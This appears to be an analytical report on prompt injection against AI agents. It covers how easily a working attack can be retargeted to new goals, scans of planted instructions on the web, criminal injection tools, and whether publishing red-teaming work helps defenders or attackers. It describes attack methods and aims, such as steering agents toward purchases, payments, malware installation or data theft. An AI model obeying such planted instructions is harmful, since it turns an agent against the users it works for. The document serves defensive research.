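In the first example of retargeting, 18 of the seller's 20 working texts also sold kettle B, a rate of 90%. To see how uncertain that figure is, we can use the Wilson interval, which suits small samples. For an observed rate $\hat p$ from $n$ independent trials, with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

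With $\hat p = 0.9$ and $n = 20$, the interval runs from 70% to 97%, so the seller's texts might fail after anywhere from 3% to 30% of switches. With 180 successes out of 200, the interval narrows to between 85% and 93%.

Published tests are often small enough for sampling error to matter. *Prismata* (2026), which presents a defence for web agents, reports that a WASP attack on the undefended agent succeeded in one of 21 tries in one goal setting and in none of 21 in another. The confidence intervals run from about 1% to 23% and from 0% to 15%, so the results don't show that either setting was easier to attack.

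Adding trials improves an estimate less when the trials resemble one another. Dziemian and colleagues give a 95% interval of 4.68% to 4.96% for attacks on agents with specialised tools. Treating every attempt as independent gives an interval about that narrow, but a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results, and some reused the same template many times. For retargeting, it is better to calculate the interval from differences between pages than between individual runs.

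A reasonable test might use 40 working attacks for each of four agents, all on separate pages, and switch each attack to five new targets with three runs per target, for a total of 2,400 runs. ANGLER's runs took between 64 and 300 seconds on average, depending on the model, so the switched attacks would take roughly 43 to 200 hours. The comparisons would add to that time, but ANGLER's main results already come from 7,200 runs for each of its two attackers.

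### What the main studies report

| Study | Retargeting success rate | Overall rate | Distance between targets | Tries per target | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Yes | Can be calculated | New value only | One, with no extra queries to make the switch | One correct step |
| Andriushchenko and colleagues | No | One template's score over all tasks | 11 kinds of harm | One | Whole task, with partial credit |
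| CAISI | No | No | Five tasks, mild to severe | One and 25 | Whole malicious task |
| Dziemian and colleagues | No | No | Only goals related to the user's task | Varied by participant | Harmful action, usually concealed from the user |
| OpenAI | No | No | New goals and settings together | Success plotted against queries in some tests | The stated goal |
| Huang and colleagues | No | No | Five groups of goals | 100 runs per website, shared among goals | Whole malicious task, with clicks reported separately |

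Only AdvAgent reports a retargeting success rate, and it used the shortest distance and the easiest definition of success. The studies that score whole tasks or cover a wider range of goals don't track whether a working attack still succeeds when it is switched to another goal.

ANGLER may come closest to having the missing data. Its attacker often starts from an attack that worked in an earlier run and has a language model rewrite it for an assigned goal, which may differ from the earlier one. The system records the outcome of each run and how it produced each attack. Huang and colleagues could therefore count how often successful attacks succeeded again after the system rewrote them for a new goal. This would give a first estimate for whole tasks on current models, though it would not isolate the effect of changing the goal, because the system also rewrites the wording and chooses which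 attacks to run.

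## How much does controllability add to misuse risk?

Controllability probably adds little to misuse risk now. Most injections researchers have found on the open web are crude, and many are pranks or attempts to keep AI crawlers away. Anyone who can plant a one-line instruction can change its target without a special method. Controllability could matter more as agents get harder to attack, because each working attack will then be more valuable.

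The argument for worrying is that finding a working attack takes time, skill and money, but changing its target afterwards takes almost none of these. One attack could then be used for many crimes, including by people who couldn't have made it. AdvAgent's results support the claim that retargeting is easy, at least for swapping one product for another, but the argument's other steps are less well supported.

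### How expensive is the first attack?

*SecPO* (2026), which presents a way to train models to resist prompt injection, estimates the cost of an attack in dollars. Before the training, a successful attack cost $5.92 on average and took 109 queries to the victim. Afterwards it cost $34.90 and took 227 queries. The medians were lower, at $2.56 and $13.20, so a few expensive attacks pulled the averages up. These figures leave out attacks that never succeeded, so the full cost per success would be higher. They also leave out the cost of building the attacking system.

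Even when a new attack costs $34.90 to make, reuse saves little money. Suppose our seller switches such an attack to 20 new products, with AdvAgent's retargeting rate of 98.5% and no cost per switch. By the earlier formula, reuse saves about $690 compared with making 20 new attacks. For the $5.92 attack, it saves about $117. Both savings would be small to a criminal who expects to steal thousands of dollars.

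The saving from reuse grows in proportion to the cost of the first attack, though. When defensive training makes attacks nearly six times as expensive, reusing one saves nearly six times as much. The university researchers couldn't afford to train against GPT-5.6 Sol, so anyone who found a reliable attack on it would have a good reason to reuse it.

### What else does each crime need?

An attacker has to put the text where a suitable agent will read it. Our seller already has a product page, so switching from kettle A to kettle B needs no new access. But someone who wants a company's customer database has to get the text to an agent working inside the company, and a product page is little help with that.

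*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two databases of internet-connected machines. Of the injections it found, 78.4% were placed by site operators on their own sites, 20.1% were in material such as job adverts on other people's platforms, and only 1.4% were in comments and similar user contributions. A site operator can retarget an injection at any time, but has to wait for agents to visit.

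Attackers may also need to know something about the victim. Dziemian and colleagues point out that real attackers would need separate reconnaissance to learn details that competition participants already had, such as the names of an agent's tools. They treat their success rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single injection, and warn against reading them as the frequency of real attacks. The need for reconnaissance also makes some retargeting harder. An attacker can swap one kettle for another without any reconnaissance, but may need a lot to switch from a kettle to a particular user's emails.

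The agent must then have permission to do what the attacker wants. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports a survey by the security company Menlo, which found that 36% of consumers had given agents access to their email, 29% to cloud storage and 20% to financial accounts. An instruction to send money can't work on an agent with no way to pay, however easily the attacker can change the amount or the recipient.

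A simple calculation shows how these conditions combine. If $N$ agents read the text, a share $b$ have the necessary permission and a share $s$ of those obey, the expected number of successes is

$$N \times b \times s$$

With 10,000 visits, the 20% from Menlo's survey, and the 0.6% obedience rate that Khodayari and colleagues measured for commercial models summarising web pages, an attack would succeed 12 times. These numbers come from different settings, so this is only an illustration. Retargeting makes it easier to try another target and lets the attacker choose the most profitable one, but it doesn't increase the number of visits or give an agent new permissions. If visitors use several companies' models, weak transfer between models reduces the total further.

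An attacker can also make money from many victims without changing the target. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) simulates attacks in which a false news item misleads trading agents. Writing the item with a language model costs less than a cent, and each agent that believes it places about $16,000 of orders. The attacker, who trades first, earns roughly $10 per agent. If a thousand agents read the same feed, the attacker would earn about $10,000 from one text with one target. The number of victims matters more here than the number of targets, though the dollar estimate depends on assumptions about how far the orders move the price.

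### One fix can stop every version

If an attacker makes twenty versions of an attack by changing only the request, all twenty use the same method. A developer who trains the model to resist that method may stop them all at once, as OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 suggest. Twenty unrelated attacks would be less vulnerable to a single fix.

Reused wording is also easier to find, because every page that contains it gives defenders another chance to notice it. Khodayari and colleagues began their search with nearly 4,000 phrases known or likely to appear in injections, and Google also started from popular phrases in a scan it published in April 2026.

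A fix protects only the products that receive it, and attackers can look for another method. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect prompt injection isn't a problem you solve and move on from. How much an attacker gains by reusing an attack therefore depends on how many targets they can reach before the fix arrives. No source here measures how long that takes.

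Planted instructions often stay online for a long time. Khodayari and colleagues checked archived copies of the pages from their main search, and about two thirds of the copies available from a year earlier already contained an injection. Some of these injections may no longer work on newer models, so the number of injections on the web is a poor guide to how many attacks still work.

### Do less skilled attackers benefit?

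Replacing a product's name takes no technical skill, so a controllable attack should be useful to people who couldn't have made it. But they still have to obtain it and want to use it. *What Victims Take Away* (2026) studied players who could see the prompt injections used against them. The players mainly reused attacks that had succeeded. Most of this reuse came from players who were already attacking others, and it didn't draw in many newcomers.

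This is limited evidence about crime because criminals have different motives from players. It does suggest that a working text may help existing attackers more than it creates new ones, which could still increase the number of attacks considerably.

People without the skill to write an attack can also buy one. In a July 2026 post, *Notes from Underground*, the email security company Proofpoint reported that its researchers had found subscriptions to injection tools on closed criminal forums, starting at about $150 a month. The tools generate injections for emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages. Proofpoint's examples include injections meant to steal financial data, spreadsheets and passwords.

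At that price, one month of the cheapest subscription costs more than four times as much as *SecPO*'s average attack on its hardened model. Buyers may be paying mostly for convenience. Proofpoint gives no success rates or sales figures and doesn't test whether a buyer can switch a working text to a new goal. It calls the methods experimental and doubts that an agent would process one of the examples as intended. It also thinks most criminals have little reason to change their methods while tricking people still works so well.

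Later coverage doesn't add independent evidence. Underhill (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, repeats the $150 price in November and notes that Proofpoint had not established wide exploitation. Advertisements are also a weak guide to what a tool can do. Rapid7, a security company that has reviewed criminal AI tools, says independent verification of their capabilities is often limited.

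Attackers can also hire an expert. Since January 2026, Sophos has seen more offers on underground forums to hire or work with people who can put AI to criminal use, including prompt engineers. So far, only a limited number of the criminals it follows use generative AI in their toolkits for deceiving people. A controllable attack would make a hired expert's work more useful, because the customer could change the target without paying again.

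### What have researchers found on the open web?

Khodayari and colleagues confirmed 15,387 injections on 2,042 websites and servers. They sorted them by aim:

| Aim | Injections | Websites and servers |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detecting AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
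| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a product, person or source | 1,521 | 139 |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 |

An injection can have more than one aim, so the rows add up to more than the total. Only 13 injections were attempts to steal data, while thousands seem to come from site owners who don't want AI systems to use their content. Promotion is the most relevant group for our seller, and it includes 1,040 attempts to recommend particular content or products.

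The scan also gives some evidence of reuse. Khodayari and colleagues grouped the texts into 363 templates, of which 54 covered 95% of all cases. Many texts from the same template differed only in a topic, number or name. So people plant instructions with a replaceable part, much like AdvAgent's, and don't need an attack model to make them.

These texts rarely worked. The researchers gave 100 of them to 13 models in four formats and asked each model to summarise the page. Their results add up to 81 runs out of 5,200 (1.6%) in which a model followed the planted instruction. The highest rate was 8%, for small models that received the page as plain text. The test didn't cover agents that can send emails or make payments. Even so, the low rates show that people can copy and adapt a template widely without having a working attack to retarget.

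Sewani, of the security company Forcepoint, interprets shared templates differently in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*. He describes ten cases whose aims include stealing a secret key, deleting files and sending $5,000 to a stranger. He argues that shared templates on several domains suggest organised tooling, and that one of them may be a test to find vulnerable systems before a more serious attack.

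Repeated templates may come from organised tooling, but people also copy text from one another. Two of the most common templates in the larger scan each appeared on hundreds of websites or servers, and both asked only for useless output. Four others in the top ten appeared on hundreds of pages of a single site, where the owner may have pasted the same line everywhere or a publishing system may have repeated it. To show organised tooling, researchers would need evidence that the sites share an owner, supplier or payment account, which Sewani doesn't provide. Two of his ten cases ask for a poem about corn or repeated mentions of cows, and look more like jokes than preparation for a crime.

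Some attempts are clearly aimed at money. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published twelve cases in March 2026. One page was meant to make agents buy a particular pair of running shoes, which is almost exactly what our kettle seller wants. Others were meant to obtain a donation or a paid subscription. In a separate case, a scam advert contained instructions telling an AI advert reviewer to approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had worked on a real review system.

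Both companies' reports describe the $5,000 payment on the same website, so adding the reports together would count one incident twice. Unit 42 also found the payment on a second site with a similar name, which shows how a shared template can come from one person rather than a market in attack tools.

Among the injections Unit 42 detected, the most common aim was irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by data destruction (14.2%). Unauthorised transactions made up 6.2%. For attempts to get past AI moderation, the post gives 9.5% in the text and 5.5% in a chart, without explaining the difference. All of these figures describe what the injections were meant to do. Unit 42 has little information about which attacks succeed, so it rates severity by aim, and a joke that asks for a database to be deleted can count as critical.

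Google's scan is the main evidence that malicious injections are increasing. Google searched several monthly snapshots of the public web, each with two to three billion pages, and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. It doesn't publish the underlying counts, so the rise could be from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. It also doesn't say whether it counted pages or sites. If it counted pages, one site that repeated the same injection on hundreds of pages could account for much of the increase. The snapshots also leave out most social media.

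Most of the malicious injections that Google found were simple experiments and pranks by individual site owners. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* concludes from the Google and Forcepoint reports that neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. This conclusion fits Google's findings better than Sewani's remark about organised tooling does. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because agents can now do more and attackers can use AI to reduce their costs.

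### Attempts and harm

None of these web scans identifies a person or company that lost money or data. The scans could miss such losses, because they detect planted text but don't monitor the agents that read it. A victim may also not know why an agent made a payment.

Reports from customers' machines and inboxes come closer to showing harm. According to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, the security firm Forever Security found instructions on a customer's computer that told an AI agent to install malware and steal login tokens. The firm says it stopped the attack before it did any meaningful damage. The attackers had found a new way to deliver malware that was about two years old and came from an earlier campaign. The firm's researchers reproduced the attack on two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code.

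Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* describes a phishing campaign that the security company Barracuda analysed in October 2026. With each email, the attackers tried to trick the recipient into opening a malicious attachment and to make the recipient's AI assistant describe the message as legitimate or urgent. The phishing could succeed even if the assistant ignored the injection. Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that another company, Zscaler, found websites designed to make agents send cryptocurrency payments. The existence of these websites doesn't show that attackers received any payments.

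Attackers can also plant instructions in software that people install for their agents. Ox Security examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported in November. They included MCP servers, which connect agents to outside tools and data, and skills, which are packages that teach an agent to do a task. Ox found prompt injection or harmful instructions in tool descriptions in 22% of the MCP servers it had flagged as suspicious and 26% of the flagged skills. Ox also says that 44% contained instructions directing agents to send data out, a figure the article gives when discussing skills.

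These percentages apply only to components that Ox had already flagged, not to all skills, and the article doesn't say how many there were. Ox sells protection against such threats, and its figures don't show how many people installed the components or lost data. Malicious components still deserve attention because the victim, rather than the attacker, puts the instructions in front of the agent and often gives it the permissions it needs to follow them. If the publisher can update a component after people install it, changing the target could be as simple as releasing a new version.

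### Does anything link real attacks to published red-teaming tools?

None of these sources traces a real attack to a published red-teaming tool. Proofpoint doesn't say that the criminal tools it found were based on academic code, and none of the web scans identifies text written by AdvAgent or a similar system.

Sewani comes closest to suggesting a link. He says one donation scam uses a form of persuasion that resembles patterns in academic red-teaming research. The resemblance doesn't show whether the scammer read that research, copied someone who had, or thought of the idea independently.

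Google looked for more direct evidence on public web pages up to February 2026. It didn't see significant numbers of advanced attacks, such as those using the data-theft prompts that security researchers published in 2025, and concluded that attackers were not yet using this research at scale. Its method might miss attacks written by a good attack model, because it first selected pages with familiar phrases, and text that such a model wrote for one page might contain none of them.

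## Does agent red-teaming help defenders or attackers more?

Red-teaming probably helps defenders more, as long as the developer can retrain the agent and get the new version to its users. The balance shifts toward attackers when nobody updates the model. It also depends on what red-teamers publish. A developer who tests its own agent in private gives attackers nothing, so the argument that red-teaming helps attackers is mostly an argument against publishing methods, attack texts and tools.

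Criminals don't yet seem to use published attack research much, so the harm from publishing it is still largely hypothetical. Defenders do benefit, but a November 2026 study suggests that the number of successful attacks is a poor measure of how much.

### Do more attacks make better training material?

Developers can train an agent on the attacks that red-teamers find, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. OpenAI reports that this made the model much harder to hijack, with no measurable loss of general ability. Yin and colleagues take this as support for attack models that adapt to a particular defence, which can find weaknesses that a fixed library of templates would miss.

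Training on more attacks does not necessarily produce a stronger defence. He et al. compared two collections of attacks and found that training on the larger one produced the weaker defence in three of four settings. Zorz (2026) covered the result for Help Net Security on 20 November in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, writing that agents trained on the larger collection were easier to hijack.

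The researchers ran two existing attack models, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, and kept every text that worked. On Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the 560 practice cases and collected 7,132 texts, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. On Llama, the two collected similar numbers of texts, 1,783 and 1,671.

He and colleagues then trained copies of each model on each collection in two ways. Some copies learned to imitate what the original agent did when it was not under attack. Others learned by trial and error and were rewarded for finishing the user's task without obeying the planted text.

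The test used 40 cases from AgentDojo and three kinds of attack that were new to the agents. One kind used fixed texts, and the other two rewrote them after each failure, for up to about 250 attempts per case. The table gives the highest of the three hijack rates, with the number of cases in brackets. The last column is for a third attack model, which He and colleagues built as part of PIPETTE.

| Model and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
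|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reward | 27.5% (11) | 47.5% (19) | 20.0% (8) |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% (6) | 12.5% (5) | 2.5% (1) |
| Llama, reward | 25.0% (10) | 27.5% (11) | 10.0% (4) |
| Llama, imitation | 15.0% (6) | 20.0% (8) | 5.0% (2) |

"Easier to hijack" here means easier than an agent trained on the smaller collection, not easier than an agent with no training. Zorz explains that the researchers picked these 40 cases because simple attacks had already succeeded in them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B, so training on either collection probably helped that model. Whether it helped Llama is less clear. The two adaptive attacks hijacked the untrained Llama in 7.5% and 17.5% of the cases, below the 25.0% and 27.5% in the table, but the table's figures also include the fixed attack.

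The evidence that more attacks make things worse is weak. Three of the four differences between RL-Hammer and PISmith are only one or two cases. The largest is eight cases, or 20 percentage points, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 41 points if we treat the two results as independent. The two collections for Llama were also almost the same size, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of volume. In the other two comparisons, PISmith's collection was much larger, and it did clearly worse in one and slightly better in the other. The study still shows that a much larger collection can fail to produce a better defence.

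### Many copies of the same attack

He and colleagues think the attack models got stuck on one method. Once an attack model finds a method that works, such as convincing the agent that its user's task is already finished, it can keep earning its reward by repeating it. Both attack models include measures to encourage variety, but these are based on wording. RL-Hammer's developers had found that it could satisfy such a check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

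To test this explanation, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful text diverted the agent, leaving out task-specific details. They condensed the descriptions into a list of basic strategies. Another model then graded, from 0 to 1, how well the list explained a separate set of attacks. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama, and PISmith's stopped improving after the first two rounds of measurement.

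PIPETTE's attack model earns an extra reward when a successful text uses a strategy that the list doesn't yet cover. It reached about 0.60 and 0.77. It also collected more texts than either of the other two methods, 8,299 on Qwen3-4B and 2,112 on Llama, and produced the lowest hijack rate in every row of the table. So a large collection isn't a disadvantage if its texts are varied.

He et al. say they haven't shown that a lack of variety is the only cause. The collections also differed in size and in how the researchers sampled from them, and nobody has checked the grading model against human judgement.

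Some of the hijack rates may also be low because training made the agents less capable. An agent that fails at most of its user's tasks will also fail at many of an attacker's. Llama completed 40% of ordinary tasks before training. After training on RL-Hammer's or PISmith's attacks, it completed 26% to 30% with the reward method and 15% to 16% with imitation. With PIPETTE's own training method, which rewards or penalises individual pieces of the agent's output, both small models did slightly better on ordinary tasks than before training.

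### One fix for many targets

Distinguishing an attack's method from its wording matters even more when the attack can be switched to a new target. He et al. point out that names, email addresses and account numbers dominate the usual measures of text similarity. An attack text promoting kettle A and a copy promoting kettle B can therefore enter a training set as two separate successes, although the second teaches the agent almost nothing new.

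One fix can stop both the kettle A and kettle B versions of the attack, but only if the agent learns to recognise how the text gets it to obey. If the agent learns only to distrust text about kettle A, the seller can switch the attack to kettle B.

Suppose an attacker has 20 targets, and training blocks any given method with a probability of 90% (all the numbers here are invented). If every target needs its own method, the attacker keeps two targets on average. If one method works for all 20, the average is still two, but the attacker keeps either everything or nothing. Now give the attacker $k$ independent methods, each of which works for every target. If training blocks each method with probability $f$, the chance that at least one survives is

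$$1 - f^k$$

With $f = 0.9$ and $k = 5$, this is 41%, so the attacker keeps about eight targets on average. With five methods that each worked for only one target, the attacker would keep an average of 0.5 targets.

Controllability therefore makes each fix more valuable and each oversight more harmful. A developer who blocks four of the five methods has protected none of the 20 targets, because the fifth method can still be switched to any of them. This is a strong reason to prioritize variety over quantity when choosing training attacks.

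Some evidence suggests that defensive training can carry over to new attacker goals. The complete PIPETTE system was trained without any of AgentDojo's malicious tasks, yet five kinds of fixed attack hijacked its version of Qwen3-4B in only 0.48% of cases on average, compared with 33.29% for the original model. But the user's task, the tools and the wording of the attacks also changed, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of new goals.

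A cleaner experiment would test a trained agent on familiar attack methods with new goals, and on new methods with familiar goals. If the agent resists familiar methods whatever the goal, its training has taught it enough to stop retargeted attacks.

PIPETTE also teaches agents to check whether each planned action serves the user's task, which could stop an attack whatever its method. The check should work well against a planted instruction to send the parcel to a stranger, but less well against a swap from kettle A to kettle B.

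### Defences that only look strong

A defence can also look effective only because nobody has attacked it hard enough. He and colleagues compared PIPETTE with two training methods from other groups, Meta-SecAlign and SecOPD. The table gives the average hijack rate under five kinds of fixed attack and the rate under the stronger of the two adaptive attacks.

| Defence | Model | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attack |
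|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81% | 12.5% |
| SecOPD | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.52% | 30.0% |
| PIPETTE | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.48% | 5.0% |
| PIPETTE | GPT-OSS-20B | 2.24% | 10.0% |

On Qwen3.6-27B, the adaptive attack shows a large difference between SecOPD and PIPETTE, which look equally good under the fixed attacks. It does so even though a small, four-billion-parameter model wrote the attack texts. Part of the jump between the columns comes from the test cases, since the adaptive attack ran only on the 40 difficult ones. But both defences faced the same cases, so this doesn't explain the gap between them.

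But red-teaming can also give false comfort. PIPETTE's 5% comes from testing one kind of attacker with a limited number of tries, and He and colleagues expect that a larger budget might raise it. They also went through the process only once, so they never trained an attack model against the finished agent, a step that made attacks on GPT-5.6 much more successful.

### Would attackers find the weaknesses anyway?

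If criminals would discover an attack on their own, keeping it secret mainly harms defenders. This argument is convincing for simple injections, because contestants wrote thousands of successful ones by hand and website owners already copy and adapt planted text without help from researchers.

The argument that attackers would find these methods anyway is much less convincing for the strongest attacks. The university researchers' attack model had no success against GPT-5.6 until they trained it on easier targets. Google also saw few signs that criminals were using even the advanced methods that researchers had already published, and people who don't copy a public method were probably not about to invent it. But Google's observation also weakens the case against publication, because it suggests that few criminals were waiting for the research.

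### One success is enough

Attackers can choose where to attack, and red-teaming can't remove that advantage. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) describes how this affects research. An attack counts as a success if it breaks one version of one model under favourable conditions, while people expect a defence to work on many models, withstand attackers who adapt and leave the system useful. Criminals benefit from the same imbalance, and a controllable attack lets them use one success for several purposes.

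This helps a data thief more than our seller, because the thief may need only one success and the seller needs many. Getting the agent to obey may also not be enough. If the user has to approve each payment, the attacker must deceive the user as well.

### When fixes arrive late

A company that hosts its own agent can replace the model for all its customers at once. The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, can publish a safer version but can't change the copies people already have. A small business may not know which version its agent uses. Even if researchers wait to publish an attack until the main developers have fixed it, the attack may keep working for a long time on agents that run older copies.

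Open weights let outsiders repair models. He and colleagues hardened four open models with between 4 and 27 billion parameters, and hardened models from Meta-SecAlign and SecOPD are available for others to use. But both methods made models worse at ordinary tasks. The Meta-SecAlign version of Llama completed 29.9% of ordinary tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 40.2% for the original, and SecOPD lowered Qwen3.6-27B's completion rate from 93.8% to 84.5%, so a business that has never noticed an attack might reasonably keep the original model.

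Small businesses can also add protection without retraining anything, but this can make the agent complete fewer tasks. He et al. tested PromptGuard, a filter that looks for planted instructions, on an agent using Qwen3-4B. The filter reduced the hijack rate under fixed attacks from 33.3% to 10.3%, but the agent completed only 25.5% of users' tasks under attack, compared with 44.5% without the filter, probably because the filter discards everything in a flagged document.

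CaMeL, a system that plans the agent's actions before it reads any outside text, did better. It reduced hijacks to 1.7%, and the agent completed 37.1% of users' tasks under attack. Changing an attack's target can't defeat a system like this in the way it might defeat a trained model, because the planted text has little influence over which tools the agent uses. But the system may not stop an attack that swaps one kettle for another.

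### Tools that replace skill

Published tools can let people carry out attacks that they couldn't have designed. The clearest evidence comes from agents that break into computer networks, rather than from attacks on agents. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas et al., 2025) presents a system in which a language model plans a break-in and specialised programs carry out the steps. It reached important machines or data in 37 of 40 simulated networks, while the best earlier system based on language models did so in 3. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model fees. Smaller models also succeeded in most of the networks. This means that much of the necessary skill was in the software, which the researchers released to the public.

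*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) classifies 60 of 113 agent systems for security work (53.1%) as offensive or dual-use, meaning able to serve either side. This shows how much technology attackers and defenders share, but it doesn't measure how often anyone has misused these systems, and almost any good testing tool would count as dual-use. Because the survey's figure covers agents that do security work, it also doesn't measure how many published attacks on agents are dangerous.

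Defenders lack skill too. Singer and colleagues point out that human red teams are expensive, and a cheap automated one could test networks that would otherwise go untested. They also claim that dual-use security tools have historically helped defenders more than attackers. They cite earlier work for this claim but don't test it, and they have an interest in believing it because they are releasing such a tool.

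Defenders may find it harder than attackers to benefit from automation. In the survey by Shahriar and colleagues, 39 of 47 offensive systems could work from start to finish with little or no human involvement, compared with 5 of 35 defensive ones. Shahriar and colleagues attribute this partly to caution, since disconnecting the wrong machine can disrupt a business. An attacker's tool can fail 20 times without harming its owner. These are mostly research systems, though, so real security teams and criminals may use automation differently.

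Our seller can switch the attack to a different kettle without such a tool. Tools matter more for getting the first attack to work and for goals that need entirely new text.

### When does publication favour defence?

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a way to weigh these arguments. They identify several factors that determine whether publishing research does more to help people misuse a technology or to help others prevent misuse. The paper predates today's agents, so the last column of this table applies their factors to retargetable attacks and is not their own conclusion.

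| Factor | What it asks | Retargetable attacks on agents |
|---|---|---|
| Independent discovery | Would each side get the knowledge anyway? | Attackers probably would for simple injections, but less often for attacks that need a trained attack model |
| Ability to use it | Can each side understand and apply it? | Almost anyone can change a target, but retraining an agent takes expertise and money |
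| Effort on solutions | Will publication lead more people to work on a defence? | Yes at large developers, less so where nobody maintains the model |
| Effective solutions | Is a good defence possible? | Partly, since training lowers success rates without eliminating attacks |
| Spread of solutions | Can the defence reach those who need it? | Quickly for hosted agents, slowly or never for downloaded models |

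Attackers have the clearest advantage in how quickly they can use a new attack. A seller can use a finished attack text immediately, while a developer has to collect more attacks, retrain the agent and check that it still works. A fix can outweigh this advantage if one update protects millions of users.

A simple model shows how the factors interact. Let $H$ be the harm an attack would do if attackers had it and nobody fixed it. Let $d$ be the chance that attackers would discover it without help, and $r$ the share of the harm that a fix would prevent after publication. If researchers keep silent and no fix follows, the expected harm is $dH$. If they publish, it is $(1-r)H$. Publication reduces the harm when

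$$r > 1 - d$$

If attackers have an 80% chance of finding a simple injection anyway, a fix has to prevent only 20% of the harm for publication to be worthwhile. If the chance is 10%, the fix has to prevent 90%.

Controllability raises $H$ in both cases, which makes the decision more important but doesn't by itself change the answer. It can change the answer by affecting $r$, depending on the fix. Teaching agents to resist the shared method covers every target, which raises $r$ and favours publication, while a fix tied to one target barely raises $r$.

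The model understates the harm of publication because it assumes that an attack does the same harm whether one criminal discovers it or everyone reads about it. A published text that anyone can retarget would probably attract people with many different aims, so the fix would have to work better than the formula requires. The model also leaves out the option of telling only the developer, which could lead to a fix without giving the attack to anyone else.

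### How far does the comparison with software go?

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that disclosing flaws in ordinary software often helps defenders more than attackers. A software company that knows about a flaw can usually fix it and send customers the fix, and attackers might have found the flaw anyway. But Shevlane and Dafoe warn against assuming the same of AI research.

The warning seems right for attacks on agents. A software patch can close a particular hole completely, while training makes an agent less likely to obey a planted instruction but may leave a reworded version working. Attackers can also copy a planted instruction straight from the published text, whereas someone who reads about a software flaw may still have to write a program to exploit it.

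Even in software, a fix helps only those who install it. Singer and colleagues describe how attackers breached the credit-reporting company Equifax in 2017 through a flaw that had been public for two months. The attackers then found passwords stored as plain text and used them to take data from 48 databases. Disclosure had given Equifax time to fix the flaw, but it had also given the attackers the same information.

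The Equifax breach alone can't show whether disclosure causes more attacks overall, because other companies presumably patched the same flaw after the announcement and avoided break-ins. To measure the effect on attacks, researchers need to compare similar flaws with and without published exploits (working programs that use a flaw). Otherwise they may blame publication for attacks that a serious flaw would have attracted anyway. The effect on patching has two parts, release and installation, because customers may install a patch late even if the company releases it quickly.

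Language models may be shifting this balance by making exploits cheaper. Shahriar and colleagues report that one agent exploited 87% of a set of recently disclosed flaws, at about $8.80 per exploit. Another system recreated working exploits for 428 of 841 known flaws, at an average of $2.77 each. Publishing a description of a flaw may therefore now be closer to publishing an exploit, which leaves companies less time to patch.

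Working exploits can also improve patches. The survey describes a test of automatic repair tools in which the original exploit had to fail against the repaired program. The test revealed serious weaknesses in tools that had looked good on easier measures. Agent developers could similarly train an agent to resist a planted text, then retarget the text and check whether the agent still resists it.

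### Should researchers get more credit for defence?

Red-teaming helps defenders only if someone uses its results to build defences, and Zhang argues that AI security research rewards that work too little. He counted 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers cited in 16 reviews of the field, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. In 15 other surveys for which he could calculate a ratio, the average was 2.15 to 1.

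These counts depend heavily on which reviews he included. Before he removed duplicates, the 16 reviews listed 787 attack papers and 563 defence papers, or 1.40 to 1. One review of attacks on image classifiers and similar systems accounts for 172 of the attack papers and only 5 of the defence papers, and without it the ratio would be 1.10 to 1. Without a review of defences with mathematical guarantees, the ratio would be 1.92 to 1. The counts also cover AI security in general, so they don't measure research on agents specifically.

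The difference between types of conference is harder to dismiss. In his main sample, security conferences published 189 papers on attacks and 90 on defence, while AI conferences were close to even, with 332 and 297. This suggests that what reviewers reward somewhat influences what researchers produce.

Zhang gives plausible reasons for an imbalance. A researcher can publish an attack after finding one new weakness, but a later attack can discredit a defence that took much longer to build. University researchers can often show that a system fails, while protecting a product may require changes that only its manufacturer can make. Companies also keep many defences secret, so published papers probably understate how much defensive work exists.

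One good objection is that researchers in a young field may need to learn how systems fail before they can protect them, and attacks on agents are newer than most of the attacks Zhang counted. Another is that getting existing defences into products may be more useful than publishing new ones. Zhang partly accepts both and wants more support for engineering and maintenance as well as research, but he doesn't propose specific incentives.

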